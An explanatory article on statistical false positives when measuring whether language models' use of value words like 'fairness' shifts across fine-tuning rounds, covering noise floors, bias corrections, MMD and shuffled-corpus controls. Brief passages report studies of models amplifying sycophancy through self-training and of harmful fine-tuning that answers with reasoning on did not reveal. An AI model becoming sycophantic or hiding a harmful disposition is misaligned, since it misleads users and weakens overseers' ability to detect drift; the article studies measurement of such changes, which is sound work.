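# False positives in detecting semantic change in language models

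## What is being measured, and what counts as a false positive

Semantic change detection uses statistics on large bodies of text to find words whose meaning has shifted. Computational linguists developed its methods on historical writing, in which "gay", for instance, first gained the sense 'homosexual' and later largely lost the sense 'cheerful'. Developers keep retraining language models, so researchers can also ask whether a model still uses "fairness" or "harm" in the same sense after an update. A value concept is the meaning a model gives such a word, as seen in how it uses, defines and applies the word. A false positive is a reported change in something that has not changed.

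### Inferring meaning from use

Meaning can't be observed directly in a text, so the methods use the contexts in which a word appears. They rely on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. The linguist Zellig Harris gave an early statement of this idea in *Distributional Structure* (1954), defining the distribution of a linguistic element as the sum of all its environments. *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026) describes the tradition as treating semantic change, in practice, as a shift in a word's contexts over time.

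Comparing contexts requires turning them into numbers. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, give a toy example that counts how often three words occur near three others:

| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a very simple embedding, a list of numbers representing a word or text, built so that similar uses get similar lists. The usual measure of semantic change is the cosine distance between two embeddings, one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

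d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For "dog" and "cat" the products add up to 2,714 and the lengths are about 91.9 and 48.2, so the distance is 0.39. The distance between "cat" and "bird" is 0.94. Doubling every count in a row doesn't change these distances, because the cosine depends only on the proportions within each list.

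Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a neural network learns them instead of counting. Older systems such as Word2vec give each word one fixed list. Current language models compute a new list for every occurrence, so "fair" gets a different list in "a fair wage" than in "a village fair". In both cases, only relative positions matter. Grindrod and colleagues distinguish a change in a word's position from a change in its distances to other words, and argue that only a change in distances is relevant to whether speakers can understand each other.

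Whether a word's distribution is its meaning or only evidence of it remains an open question. On one view, meaning comes first and determines use, so building an embedding means reverse-engineering meaning from use. Grindrod and colleagues set this view aside without claiming to refute it. Harris denied that distribution and meaning match one to one, and pointed out that a person's store of meanings grows and changes over the years while their language stays fairly constant. If distribution is only evidence of meaning, it can change for reasons other than a change in meaning.

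Embeddings pick up more kinds of change than linguists count as semantic change. The *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Tahmasebi, Borin and Jatowt, 2018) defines semantic change in the strict sense as an existing word gaining or losing a particular meaning, but describes the border with mere change of usage as blurry. For example, a telephone was a device for conveying speech over a distance, and people now also use one for photography, scheduling and texting. It is unclear whether the word's meaning has changed or only telephones have.

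### The "fairness" example

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Training adjusts the weights, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one point in training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller set of texts. The model writes by sampling each next piece of text from its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Operators can put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's input. A model's configuration is everything about how it runs besides its weights (prompt, format, system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting, server).

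Many developers now train models partly on the models' own writing. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes the loop as sampling candidate solutions, keeping the good ones and fine-tuning on them. One common version is rejection sampling, as described in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025). The current model writes several responses to each prompt, at a temperature high enough to give variety, and a person or another model picks the best. Developers then fine-tune the model on the prompt and that best response.

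Suppose a developer runs this loop five times on one model. Round 0 is the checkpoint before the first pass, round 5 the checkpoint after the last. An analyst collects a batch of text from each, computes an embedding of "fairness" from each batch, finds a cosine distance of 0.16 between them, and reports that the model's concept of fairness has shifted. A real shift is easy to imagine. Moral psychologists now often split fairness into equality and proportionality, and a model might go from calling equal shares fair to calling shares in proportion to work fair, in the very same cases. But the 0.16 has at least six rival explanations:

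- Chance: two finite batches of sampled text differ somewhat even when one checkpoint wrote both.
- Frequency: if round 5 uses the word less often, its contexts give a rougher estimate, and rough estimates lie further apart.
- Topic: the filter may have kept more answers about pay and fewer about sport, and "fairness" has different neighbours in each.
- Prompt: the analyst may have worded the questions differently the second time.
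- Configuration: the temperature, the system prompt or the server may have differed between the two batches.
- Training as such: five rounds of fine-tuning on any text at all might have moved the embedding just as far.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran an experiment similar to this example, but with personality traits and beliefs instead of word meanings, and without a filter. They gave models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or a superstitious optimism they called "lucky", and then trained each new model on text from its predecessor. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for the trait from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified only if, from the fourth cycle on, its score was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait. They chose this threshold to stay above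 the run-to-run noise in the scoring.

The researchers repeated four of the runs that passed the threshold, using the same settings but new random seeds, the numbers that fix a computer's random choices. When they kept the same trait-bearing starting model, the rise came back in none of ten repeats for "lucky" and in five of ten for sycophancy. When they also retrained the starting model, it never came back. The score did rise in the original "lucky" run, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from that run alone that training models on their own output tends to make them more superstitious.

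### Contexts, answers and activations

An analyst of the "fairness" example can measure three different things, and much confusion comes from measuring one and reporting another.

Embeddings are naturally suited to measuring the contexts in which the model uses a word. The analyst generates open-ended text from each checkpoint and records the words around "fairness". This method is the most similar to historical work on texts, and it has the same weakness, because contexts depend on subject matter as well as meaning.

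Measuring a model's answers and stances requires asking it questions, such as whether it is fair to pay two workers the same if one produced twice as much, or whether it approves of a policy and how strongly. A change in its responses may come from a changed concept, but it need not. Two people can agree on what fairness is and still disagree about whether a tax is fair, because they believe different things about who pays it. Similarly, a model may become blunter or more inclined to agree with the user while applying the same standard as before.

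Internal activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes a text, before it produces an answer. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* because answers alone cannot distinguish a stable moral framework from "moral mimicry", the matching of phrases in the training data. In 14 models, they recorded the activations at the last word-piece of short moral scenarios, averaged them over scenarios about fairness, and subtracted the average over contrasting scenarios. This gives a direction in the space of activations that separates fairness scenarios from the contrasting ones. An analyst could compute this direction at round 0 and again at round 5, then measure the cosine distance between the two. A positive distance would mean that the network now encodes the contrast differently, but the network could still use the word "fairness"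 in all the same ways.

These measurements can disagree about the same model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The internal readings moved steadily as that share grew. With reasoning on, however, the answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice at every harmful share up to three-quarters. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers shifted too. Kaplan studied how models tend to behave, not what they mean by a word, but a study of "fairness" that looked only at answers given with reasoning on could miss a change in the same way.

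### Null hypotheses and p-values

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually the assumption that there is no effect. In the example, the null hypothesis is that round 0 and round 5 produce text involving "fairness" in the same way, so any difference between the two batches is due to random sampling. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, and failing to reject a false one is a false negative. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false positive in each test and plan for a 20% risk of a false negative, according to *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*. An analyst who tests twenty value words at the 5% level should therefore expect about one apparent shift from a model that has not changed.

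The p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions hold. If two batches from an unchanged model are at least 0.16 apart in 3 of 100 comparisons, the p-value for the analyst's finding is 0.03.

Kaplan considers a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers more than doubles after fine-tuning, from 0.4% to 0.9%. If each figure comes from 1,000 independent answers, the counts are 4 and 9. If fine-tuning did not change the rate, each of these 13 misaligned answers is equally likely to fall in either batch. Thirteen tosses of a fair coin split 9 to 4 or more unevenly about 27% of the time, so the rise is weak evidence of a real change. With 10,000 answers per batch, the counts would be 40 and 90, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in ten thousand tries.

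The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so the p-value cannot be the probability that it is true, though people often read it that way. A large p-value doesn't establish that nothing changed either, because a small or poor sample may contain little evidence either way, as Philip Stark notes in *The Value of p-Values* (2016). Stark also warns against "straw man" null hypotheses, which could never have explained the data, so rejecting them teaches nothing. "Round 0 and round 5 produce identical text" comes close to being one, because five rounds of fine-tuning change the weights, and changed weights will alter the output somewhere.

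### Two errors under one name

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, and that a very small one does not show which assumption failed. An analyst who infers a change of meaning from a small p-value can therefore be wrong in two ways. The checkpoints may not differ at all, and the result may come from an unlucky pair of samples. Or the checkpoints may differ in some way unrelated to meaning. Both are false positives for a claim about meaning, but they need different remedies, because a larger sample corrects only the first.

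Suppose that for every 100 uses of "fairness" in texts about sport, "referee" occurs nearby 40 times, "equal" 20 times and "wage" never. In texts about pay, "wage" occurs nearby 40 times, "equal" 20 times and "referee" never. Suppose also that these rates are the same at round 0 and round 5, and that the only difference is the share of uses that come from texts about pay, which rises from half to nine-tenths.

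| | "referee" | "wage" | "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Round 5 | 4 | 36 | 20 |

The cosine distance between the rows is 0.16, which matches the analyst's figure, even though the model uses the word exactly as before within each topic. Ten times as much text would leave the distance at 0.16 but lower the p-value, making the analyst more confident in a wrong conclusion.

Tahmasebi and colleagues describe two sources of false positives in historical texts. If a researcher randomly splits one word's contexts into two halves, the word's representations in the two halves will differ because the data are finite. Even if a difference correlates with time, the researcher must also make sure that no other relevant variable differs between the periods before claiming semantic change.

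Psychologists treat the misreading of a real difference as a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it intends to measure. This problem appears in one of the "lucky" runs by Roe and colleagues. The score rose to roughly the maximum by the final cycles, but the answers were mostly repeated emojis associated with luck. The text had changed, but it is doubtful that the model had become more superstitious in any useful sense, since it had nearly stopped producing sentences.

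*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which concerns language models that grade text, defines the distinction precisely. Let y\*(x, c) be the correct verdict on an item x under a criterion c. An edit T preserves the construct if y\*(Tx, c) = y\*(x, c) for every item, and changes it if the verdicts differ. In the example, moving from sport to pay preserves the construct as long as the same standard of fairness applies in both, while moving from equal to proportional shares changes it. A sound measure should respond to the second change but not the first. Nobody can tell from the text alone which type of edit has occurred, because that depends on the correct verdict. The paper points out that letting a model decide this makes the argument circular.

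A test against chance therefore rules out only one of the six alternative explanations for the 0.16. Each of the other five needs its own control condition, a comparison that matches the real one except that the claimed change cannot have occurred.

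## Why two samples of the same thing never match exactly

When one checkpoint generates two batches of text, chance makes some entries in each embedding of "fairness" too high and others too low. These errors don't cancel in a distance, because a deviation in either direction makes the distance larger. The average distance is therefore above zero even when nothing has changed. A method's noise floor is the distance it reports between two samples of the same thing.

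### Three lemmas about cosine distance

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, derived the size of the noise floor. Let x and y be embeddings of one word from two independent samples, each scaled to length 1. Both have the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The expected cosine distance between x and y equals the total variance tr(Σ), which is the sum of the variances of all the entries (Lemma 1).

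The proof works out the expected squared distance, written E‖x − y‖², in two ways. Measuring both embeddings from their mean gives

E‖x − y‖² = E‖x − μ‖² + E‖y − μ‖² − 2E[(x − μ) · (y − μ)] = 2 tr(Σ)

The last term is zero because the samples are independent. Multiplying out directly, with both lengths equal to 1, gives

E‖x − y‖² = E[1 + 1 − 2 x · y] = 2E[d(x, y)]

Halving both results shows that E[d(x, y)] = tr(Σ), however the embeddings are made. This variance is positive unless every sample produces exactly the same list. Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that analysts should measure it and rely only on larger distances. This is a minimum requirement, because tr(Σ) is the average distance when nothing has changed, and many comparisons of unchanged words will exceed it.

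Lemma 2 concerns count vectors, like the rows for "dog" and "cat" in the earlier table. If a word's neighbours are independent draws with fixed probabilities, the expected distance between two samples falls as the number of draws rises. The published proof is approximate because it expands the distance as a series and keeps only the first-order term, but a small case is easy to check exactly. Suppose "fairness" has only two possible neighbours, "equal" and "wage", each with probability one half. With one draw per sample, the samples match half the time and have nothing in common otherwise, so the average distance is 0.5. The average drops to 0.27 with two draws per sample and to about 0.01 with a hundred.

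Lemma 3 covers words with several senses, each with its own set of neighbours. Under certain conditions, the expected distance between two samples of such a word rises with its number of senses. The proof keeps only the constant term of the series, which amounts to treating similarity as the chance that two randomly drawn neighbours are the same word. More senses mean more possible neighbours, which lowers that chance.

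A second sense can raise or lower the expected distance between two samples of the same word. Dubossarsky and colleagues give each neighbour a prior count, which sets how common it tends to be. For a sense with ten neighbours, each with a prior count of 1, the expected distance in this approximation is 0.82. Adding a second sense with ten different neighbours of the same kind raises it to 0.90. If the second sense instead occurs almost entirely in one phrase, as "fairness" does in "fairness cream", a name for skin-lightening products, and "cream" has a prior count of 10, the expected distance is 0.69, lower than with one sense. The lemma holds when the senses have similar prior counts and share few neighbours. "Fairness" and "harm" can therefore have different noise floors even if they are equally frequent.

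### Averaging many uses

With current language models, analysts usually average the embeddings of a word's separate occurrences. Let m₁ be the average of n₁ independent uses from round 0, and m₂ the average of n₂ uses from round 5. Each average equals its true mean plus an error: m₁ = μ₁ + e₁ and m₂ = μ₂ + e₂. In the expected squared distance, every product of an error with something independent of it averages to zero, which leaves

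E‖m₁ − m₂‖² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + E‖e₁‖² + E‖e₂‖²

Averaging n uses divides their variance by n, so

E‖m₁ − m₂‖² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁)/n₁ + tr(Σ₂)/n₂

The first term is the true squared distance and the other two are bias. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025) derive a more general form of this result in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*. They also note that ordinary Euclidean distance and cosine similarity have a similar bias, though there is no simple formula for it.

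For a worked example, suppose every use of "fairness" has an embedding of length 1, and that the mean of these embeddings has a squared length of 0.4. The total variance must then be 0.6, because the two add up to 1. Suppose also that nothing changes between rounds. The dot product of two averages is still 0.4 on average, but the noise makes each average longer than the true mean, with an expected squared length of 0.4 + 0.6/n. With n uses on each side, the cosine distance is therefore about

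1 − 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/n)

This gives 0.070 for 20 uses per side and 0.003 for 500. With one use per side it gives 0.6, the total variance, as Lemma 1 requires. The analyst's distance of 0.16 between rounds 0 and 5 is about what eight uses per side would produce even if the meaning had not changed.

Now suppose the model keeps the same concept of fairness but uses the word less often after each round of training. The analyst compares the uses from each round with the 500 from round 0.

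| Round | Uses of "fairness" | Expected distance from round 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.069 |

On a graph, these figures would look like a concept drifting faster with every round. The frequency effect alone produces the whole curve.

More text reduces the bias but doesn't necessarily make comparisons fair. Green and colleagues took tweets containing the word "children" and assigned their authors to groups at random, so the true distance between the groups was zero. They split some samples evenly and others 90 to 10. The measured distances shrank as the samples grew from 200 tweets to 10,000, but the uneven split always gave the larger distance, by about the same ratio. This is because, with N tweets in total, the bias is 4 tr(Σ)/N for the even split and about 11.1 tr(Σ)/N for the uneven one, a ratio of 2.8 at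 any N. A researcher could thus measure a larger difference in meaning between a majority and a small minority than between two equal groups, even if the true differences were the same, however much data there was.

### Equal samples and split halves

The simplest remedy is to use the same number of occurrences in every comparison, which in the example means cutting every round to ten uses. This removes the false upward curve, but the floor is now 0.13 everywhere, so a small real change is harder to see. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) describes a similar drawback in a statistical test trained on equal-sized subsamples, which works but wastes data.

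Two samples with the same number of uses of a word can still have different amounts of noise. If five rounds of training make a model more repetitive, its uses of "fairness" will vary less and tr(Σ) will fall. Matching batches by total word count doesn't guarantee equal noise either, because the batches can contain very different numbers of uses of one word.

Another option is to measure the noise floor and subtract it. The analyst splits the uses from one round into two random halves, measures the distance between them, and subtracts it from the distance between rounds. Without an adjustment for sample size, this subtracts too much, because each half contains only half the data. With 20 uses per round, the two halves of ten are about 0.13 apart, but the noise between two full rounds is only 0.070. The corrected distance for an unchanged word would average −0.06, and a real shift that added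 0.06 would only bring it up to zero.

For squared Euclidean distance, the right amount to subtract is a quarter of the sum of the two rounds' split-half distances, because the expected squared distance between two halves of a round is 4 tr(Σ)/n. A single random split gives a rough estimate. Averaging over many splits removes the variation due to how the round was split, but not the variation due to which outputs were sampled in the first place.

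### Estimates that average to the true distance

Green and colleagues avoid splitting by estimating the variance directly. For each entry, they square the difference between the two averages and subtract the squared standard error of that difference, then add up the results. In a simulation with 500 observations divided randomly into groups of 450 and 50, the uncorrected squared distance averaged 0.27 over 10,000 runs, and the corrected one averaged 0. The simulated entries had a total variance of 12, so the bias formula gives the same uncorrected value, 12 × (1/450 + 1/50) ≈ 0.27.

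Cosine distance needs a different correction, because its bias comes from the vector lengths in the denominator. Green and colleagues subtract the estimated noise from each squared length and leave the dot product unchanged. In tests on tweets containing "racism", this removed most but not quite all of the bias.

These corrections depend on a good estimate of the variance, which is easy to get wrong when uses are not independent. Green and colleagues simulated an extreme case by entering every observation twice. Subtracting the ordinary variance estimate then removed only about half of the inflation, while subtracting an estimate that treated each pair as one unit removed nearly all of it. Six uses of "fairness" in one model answer are not independent either, because they share a topic and a line of argument, so the analyst has to treat the whole answer as one unit.

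Standard statistical tools can also bring the bias back. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, but each resample adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data, which doubles the bias. Whitening, which rescales embeddings so that every direction has equal variance, reintroduced bias in Green and colleagues' simulations.

Neuroscientists had met the same problem when comparing patterns of brain activity, and they developed cross-validated distances to solve it. The analyst splits the uses from each round into two independent parts, A and B, computes the difference between rounds separately in each, and takes the dot product:

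D = (m₁ᴬ − m₂ᴬ) · (m₁ᴮ − m₂ᴮ)

An ordinary squared distance multiplies a noisy difference by itself, and the square of the noise is always positive. A cross-validated distance multiplies two estimates of the difference, each with its own independent noise. The result is the true squared distance plus three products involving noise, all of which average to zero, as Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam showed in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016). In *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016), Walther and colleagues stress that such distances have an interpretable zero point, unlike conventional ones. For a word whose meaning hasn't changed, the cross-validated distance averages zero at any word frequency.

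Any single estimate can be negative, and about half of the estimates for an unchanged word will be. Rounding the negative values up to zero restores the upward bias.

Cross-validation also makes estimates more variable. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) found in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* that when the data are split into M parts, the variance due to noise alone is M/(M − 1) times that of the ordinary estimate. This variance doubles with two parts and rises by a ninth with ten.

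Their paper also shows how noise can create a pattern among distances. They simulated four conditions with no true differences, but with noise that was slightly correlated (0.15) between neighbours in the sequence. They compared a model that grouped conditions 1 and 2 against 3 and 4 with one that grouped 1 and 3 against 2 and 4. The first model fit better in about 77% of simulations with ordinary distances, and in 50% with cross-validated distances. The same could happen with training rounds. If an analyst samples them in order and neighbouring rounds share some disturbance, such as a server setting, those rounds will look alike and the sequence will resemble gradual drift. Cross-validation removes this pattern only if parts A and B don't share the disturbance, so the analyst should collect them in separate sessions.

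All these methods correct for random error around a word's true position. They don't correct for shifts in the position itself, which frequency causes in Word2vec and similar older systems. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, trained three such systems on a copy of Wikipedia with all its words in random order. No word had meaningful neighbours, yet the similarity between two words still depended on their frequencies. They also deleted sentences containing "he" from the normal text while leaving "she" almost as common as before. With the GloVe system, "war" and "battle" could then score as more female than "hostess". Running both batches through one fixed model avoids this distortion because the model isn't trained on the batches and so can't learn their word frequencies.

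### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing averages can miss a real change. Suppose half the uses of "fairness" at round 0 clearly mean equal shares and half clearly mean shares in proportion to work, while every use at round 5 falls midway between the two. The average may be the same in both rounds.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect such a change. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it using a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two items. If x and x′ are independent uses from one round, and y and y′ from the other, then

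MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The squared maximum mean discrepancy between two rounds of samples is the sum of the average similarities within each round, minus twice the average similarity between rounds. With the dot product as the kernel, or similarity measure, it equals the squared distance between the two means. With some richer kernels, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

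The plain estimate of MMD² is biased upwards because it compares each use with itself. In the worked example with 20 uses per side, 20 of the 400 comparisons within a round are self-comparisons, which score 1, and the other 380 average 0.4. This raises the within-round average from 0.4 to 0.43. Subtracting twice the between-round average of 0.4 gives an estimate of 0.43 + 0.43 − 0.8 = 0.06 for an unchanged word, which matches the bias formula, 0.6/20 + 0.6/20 = 0.06. Gretton and colleagues' unbiased version leaves out the self-comparisons, so its estimate averages zero for an unchanged word and, like a cross-validated distance, can be negative.

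MMD can be very sensitive. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses it to check whether two sources of text are the same language model, with a kernel that counts the positions at which two outputs have the same word-piece. With an average of ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting compressed or watermarked versions of a model. It also detected fine-tuning. After only 42 steps of training Llama-3 8B on computer code, the test detected a difference in how the model continued Wikipedia passages more than half the time. An analyst who applied this test to rounds 0 and 5 would probably find a difference whether or not the meaning of "fairness" had changed.

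Work on word meaning has the same limitation. *Word Sense Detection Leveraging Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Mitsuzawa, 2025) used the unbiased estimate to compare embeddings from a Japanese newspaper between 2003 and 2020. The year 2020 stood out, and "hospital care" was among its highest-scoring words. In 2011, the year of the great earthquake and tsunami, the top words included "evacuation" and "disaster victim". Mitsuzawa connects these results to events in those years, which suggests that the method found changes in what the newspaper covered, even though "evacuation" probably meant the same thing in 2011 as in 2010.

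### The largest of many distances

Analysts often measure many words and report the one that moved most, which selects for noise. If twenty unchanged words each have 20 uses per side and an expected distance of 0.070, and the noise is spread evenly over 50 independent directions, the largest of the twenty distances will average about 0.10. With a thousand such words, the largest will average about 0.12. If the noise is concentrated in ten directions instead, individual distances vary more, and the largest of twenty averages about 0.14.

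When both samples come from the same source, bias correction makes each distance average zero, but the largest of twenty corrected distances still averages above zero. With 50 directions and a known noise floor to subtract, that largest distance averages about 0.03. With two-part cross-validation, it averages closer to 0.04 because the estimates vary more.

The problem is worse for rare words. For an unchanged word, halving the number of uses doubles both the noise floor and the typical spread around it. Ranking words by ordinary distance therefore tends to put rare words at the top. After correction, their scores are centred on zero like those of other words but still vary more, so rare words tend to fill both ends of the list.

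Agreement between rounds can also mislead. If the analyst compares rounds 1 to 5 with the same batch from round 0, an unusual round 0 batch makes all five look shifted. In simulations by Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam, two distances that shared a condition were positively correlated. Five similar distances are therefore weaker evidence of a change than five independent comparisons would be.

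Permutation tests and corrections for multiple testing can control the risk of falsely declaring a change when many words are tested, but they don't correct the inflated distance of the top-ranked word. To get a better estimate, the analyst can generate new text from both checkpoints and measure that word again. The new samples won't share the noise that put the word at the top of the list, so an unbiased estimate from them will on average equal the true distance, which is zero if the word hasn't changed.

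## Corpora in which no meaning can have changed

The formulas for the noise floor cover simple embeddings and independent uses. Researchers who study historical text process their data in several further steps, and the error from each step is hard to derive. They can instead measure the total error by running the whole procedure on a corpus (a collection of texts) in which no word can have changed its meaning. Any change the procedure finds there is a false positive. Such tests have cast doubt on a prominent finding about how language evolves, but they are harder to design than they look.

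### Two proposed laws

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, looked for regularities in six corpora of English, French, German and Chinese, most of them covering two centuries. They trained Word2vec on each decade and measured a word's rate of change as the cosine distance between its embeddings in consecutive decades. They proposed a law of conformity, under which frequent words change more slowly than rare ones, and a law of innovation, under which words with many senses change faster than equally frequent words with few.

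Both laws come from a regression, which finds the weights that let several factors best predict an outcome:

change = β₁ log(frequency) + β₂ log(senses) + decade + word + error

"Change" here is the logarithm of the cosine distance, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The decade and word terms account for decades with more change overall and for words that always score high. In every corpus, the weight on frequency, β₁, was negative (−1.24 to −0.30) and the weight on senses, β₂, was positive (0.08 to 0.53).

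Dictionaries differ on how many senses a word has, so Hamilton and colleagues estimated the number from whether the words that occur near it also occur near each other. "Mail" and "letter" occur near "postage" and near each other, which suggests that "postage" has a single sense. The words that occur near "still" occur near each other much less, so "still" counts as having many senses.

According to two proposed laws of semantic change, words change meaning faster when they are rare or have many senses. These patterns could reflect how people learn and use language. For example, speakers may be more likely to misuse rare words in new ways, or less willing to accept new uses of common ones. But noise can also produce both patterns, because the distance between two samples of an unchanged word falls with the word's frequency and often rises with its number of senses.

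Hamilton and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They decided against another common type of embedding because it would make frequent words look stable even if their meanings had changed. With Word2vec, they started each decade's training from the previous decade's embeddings and argued that this avoided the bias. They added that it might create the opposite bias, since training moves frequent words further from their starting positions.

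### Shuffled decades

In 2017, Dubossarsky and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which a law of semantic change should hold in a real historical corpus and disappear, or at least weaken, in a matched control condition. Their real corpus was English fiction from Google Books, with 10 million five-word sequences for each year from 1900 to 1999, grouped by decade.

The first control corpus contained the same sequences as the real one, shuffled across decades so that each "decade" held text from the whole century in equal parts. Its size and vocabulary were unchanged, but no word's meaning could differ between its decades. The second control consisted of 30 random samples of 10 million sequences, drawn from 250 million sequences from 1999 alone.

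The researchers first checked that the shuffled corpus worked as a control. Its average distances were smaller than those in the real corpus, varied less between words and stayed the same from decade to decade. But they were still clearly above zero, so the method measured change in every shuffled decade.

Dubossarsky and colleagues then compared distance with frequency for the 10,000 most common words. The correlation was −0.748 in the real corpus and −0.747 in the shuffled one, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. In a regression similar to the original one, frequency explained 67% of the variance in the real corpus and 56% in the shuffled one.

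Frequency may still have a real effect even though the correlations are nearly equal. A lot of real change over the century, if unrelated to frequency, would have increased the distances of common and rare words alike, which should have made the correlation weaker in the real corpus than in the shuffled one. The correlation was no weaker, so real change was either small compared with the noise or larger for rare words. Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that frequency probably plays a small role in semantic change.

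The law of innovation had weaker support. Adding the number of senses to the regression raised the explained variance in the real corpus only from 67% to 68%, and the weight on senses was almost the same in the real corpus (0.43) as in the shuffled one (0.40). The researchers attributed most of the apparent effect to the tendency of frequent words to have more senses.

The researchers also tested a law that Dubossarsky had proposed with other colleagues in 2015. Under this law, typical members of a category change less than unusual ones, so "robin" should be more stable than "parrot". Frequency and typicality together explained 65% of the variance in the real corpus and 60% in the shuffled one. They accepted that some effect remained, but it was much smaller than originally claimed.

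### How compression brought the artefact back

The researchers used the samples from 1999 to find which processing step caused the problem. They began with raw counts of each word's neighbours, for which the correlation between frequency and distance was −0.915. This is consistent with the mathematical result that count vectors are less noisy for more frequent words.

The next step converted the counts into positive pointwise mutual information, or PPMI. For a word w and a neighbour c, this is

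PPMI(w, c) = max(log[P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))], 0)

P(w, c) is the probability that the words w and c occur together, and P(w) P(c) is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. The score is the log of the ratio of the first to the second, so a pair that occurs together eight times as often as chance predicts scores log 8, or about 2.1, whether the words are common or rare. Converting to these scores weakened the correlation to −0.295.

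PPMI gives each word a list with one entry for every possible neighbour, up to 100,000 in this study. Analysts usually compress these lists with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the small set of dimensions that reproduces the full table with the least total squared error. When Dubossarsky and colleagues compressed each list to 300 numbers, the correlation returned to −0.793.

To find out why, they measured how far compression moved each word from its original PPMI list and found that it distorted rare words more than common ones. If the distortion differs from sample to sample, two embeddings of the same rare word will be far apart even when their original lists were fairly similar.

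The historical corpus showed the same pattern. This table gives the weight on frequency in the regression, with the share of variance it explained in brackets:

| Embedding | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|
| PPMI with SVD | −0.91 (67%) | −0.75 (56%) |
| PPMI alone | −0.29 (8%) | 0.06 (0%) |

The second row is the study's clearest evidence for the law of conformity. Without compression, frequency explained none of the variance in the shuffled corpus and 8% in the real one.

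But leaving out the compression creates other problems. Hamilton and colleagues had used each of three methods to list the ten English words that changed most between the 1900s and the 1990s, and checked each word against dictionaries and earlier research. They judged seven of the ten changes to be genuine for Word2vec, four for SVD and one for PPMI without compression. The PPMI list included "know" and "would", whose contexts had probably changed more than their meanings.

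### The defence of the frequency law

Dubossarsky and colleagues reported similar results for Word2vec, but their main figures came from SVD. Rettenmeier's master's thesis, *Word Embeddings* (2020), retested the law of conformity with Word2vec and two related systems, GloVe and fastText. Training them involves chance, so two runs on the same text give different embeddings. Rettenmeier reduced this noise by training each system 32 times on every period, with the text in a different order each time, then rotating the embeddings into alignment and averaging them.

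The texts came from the Corpus of Historical American English, known as COHA. Rettenmeier compared its 20 decades with 20 batches made by pooling all the texts and splitting them at random. The table shows how much of the variance in measured change frequency explained:

| System | Runs averaged | Real decades | Random batches | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 1 | 30% | 7% | 23 |
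| Word2vec | 32 | 31% | 0% | 31 |
| GloVe | 1 | 61% | 45% | 16 |
| GloVe | 32 | 62% | 25% | 37 |
| fastText | 1 | 20% | 11% | 9 |
| fastText | 32 | 35% | 8% | 27 |

Averaging reduced the artefact in the random batches but not the effect in the real decades. Rettenmeier argued that this supports the law of conformity, at least for American English. The result is evidence against the claim that frequency explains nearly as much of the measured change in text where no meaning has changed as in real text.

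Averaging doesn't fully explain the disagreement with the 2017 test, because a single run of Word2vec already gave a gap of 23 points, about twice the 11 that Dubossarsky and colleagues found. The thesis describes the earlier test as using the same corpus, but that test used Google Books. Rettenmeier also left out words with fewer than 500 occurrences in either period, which removed some of the noisiest cases.

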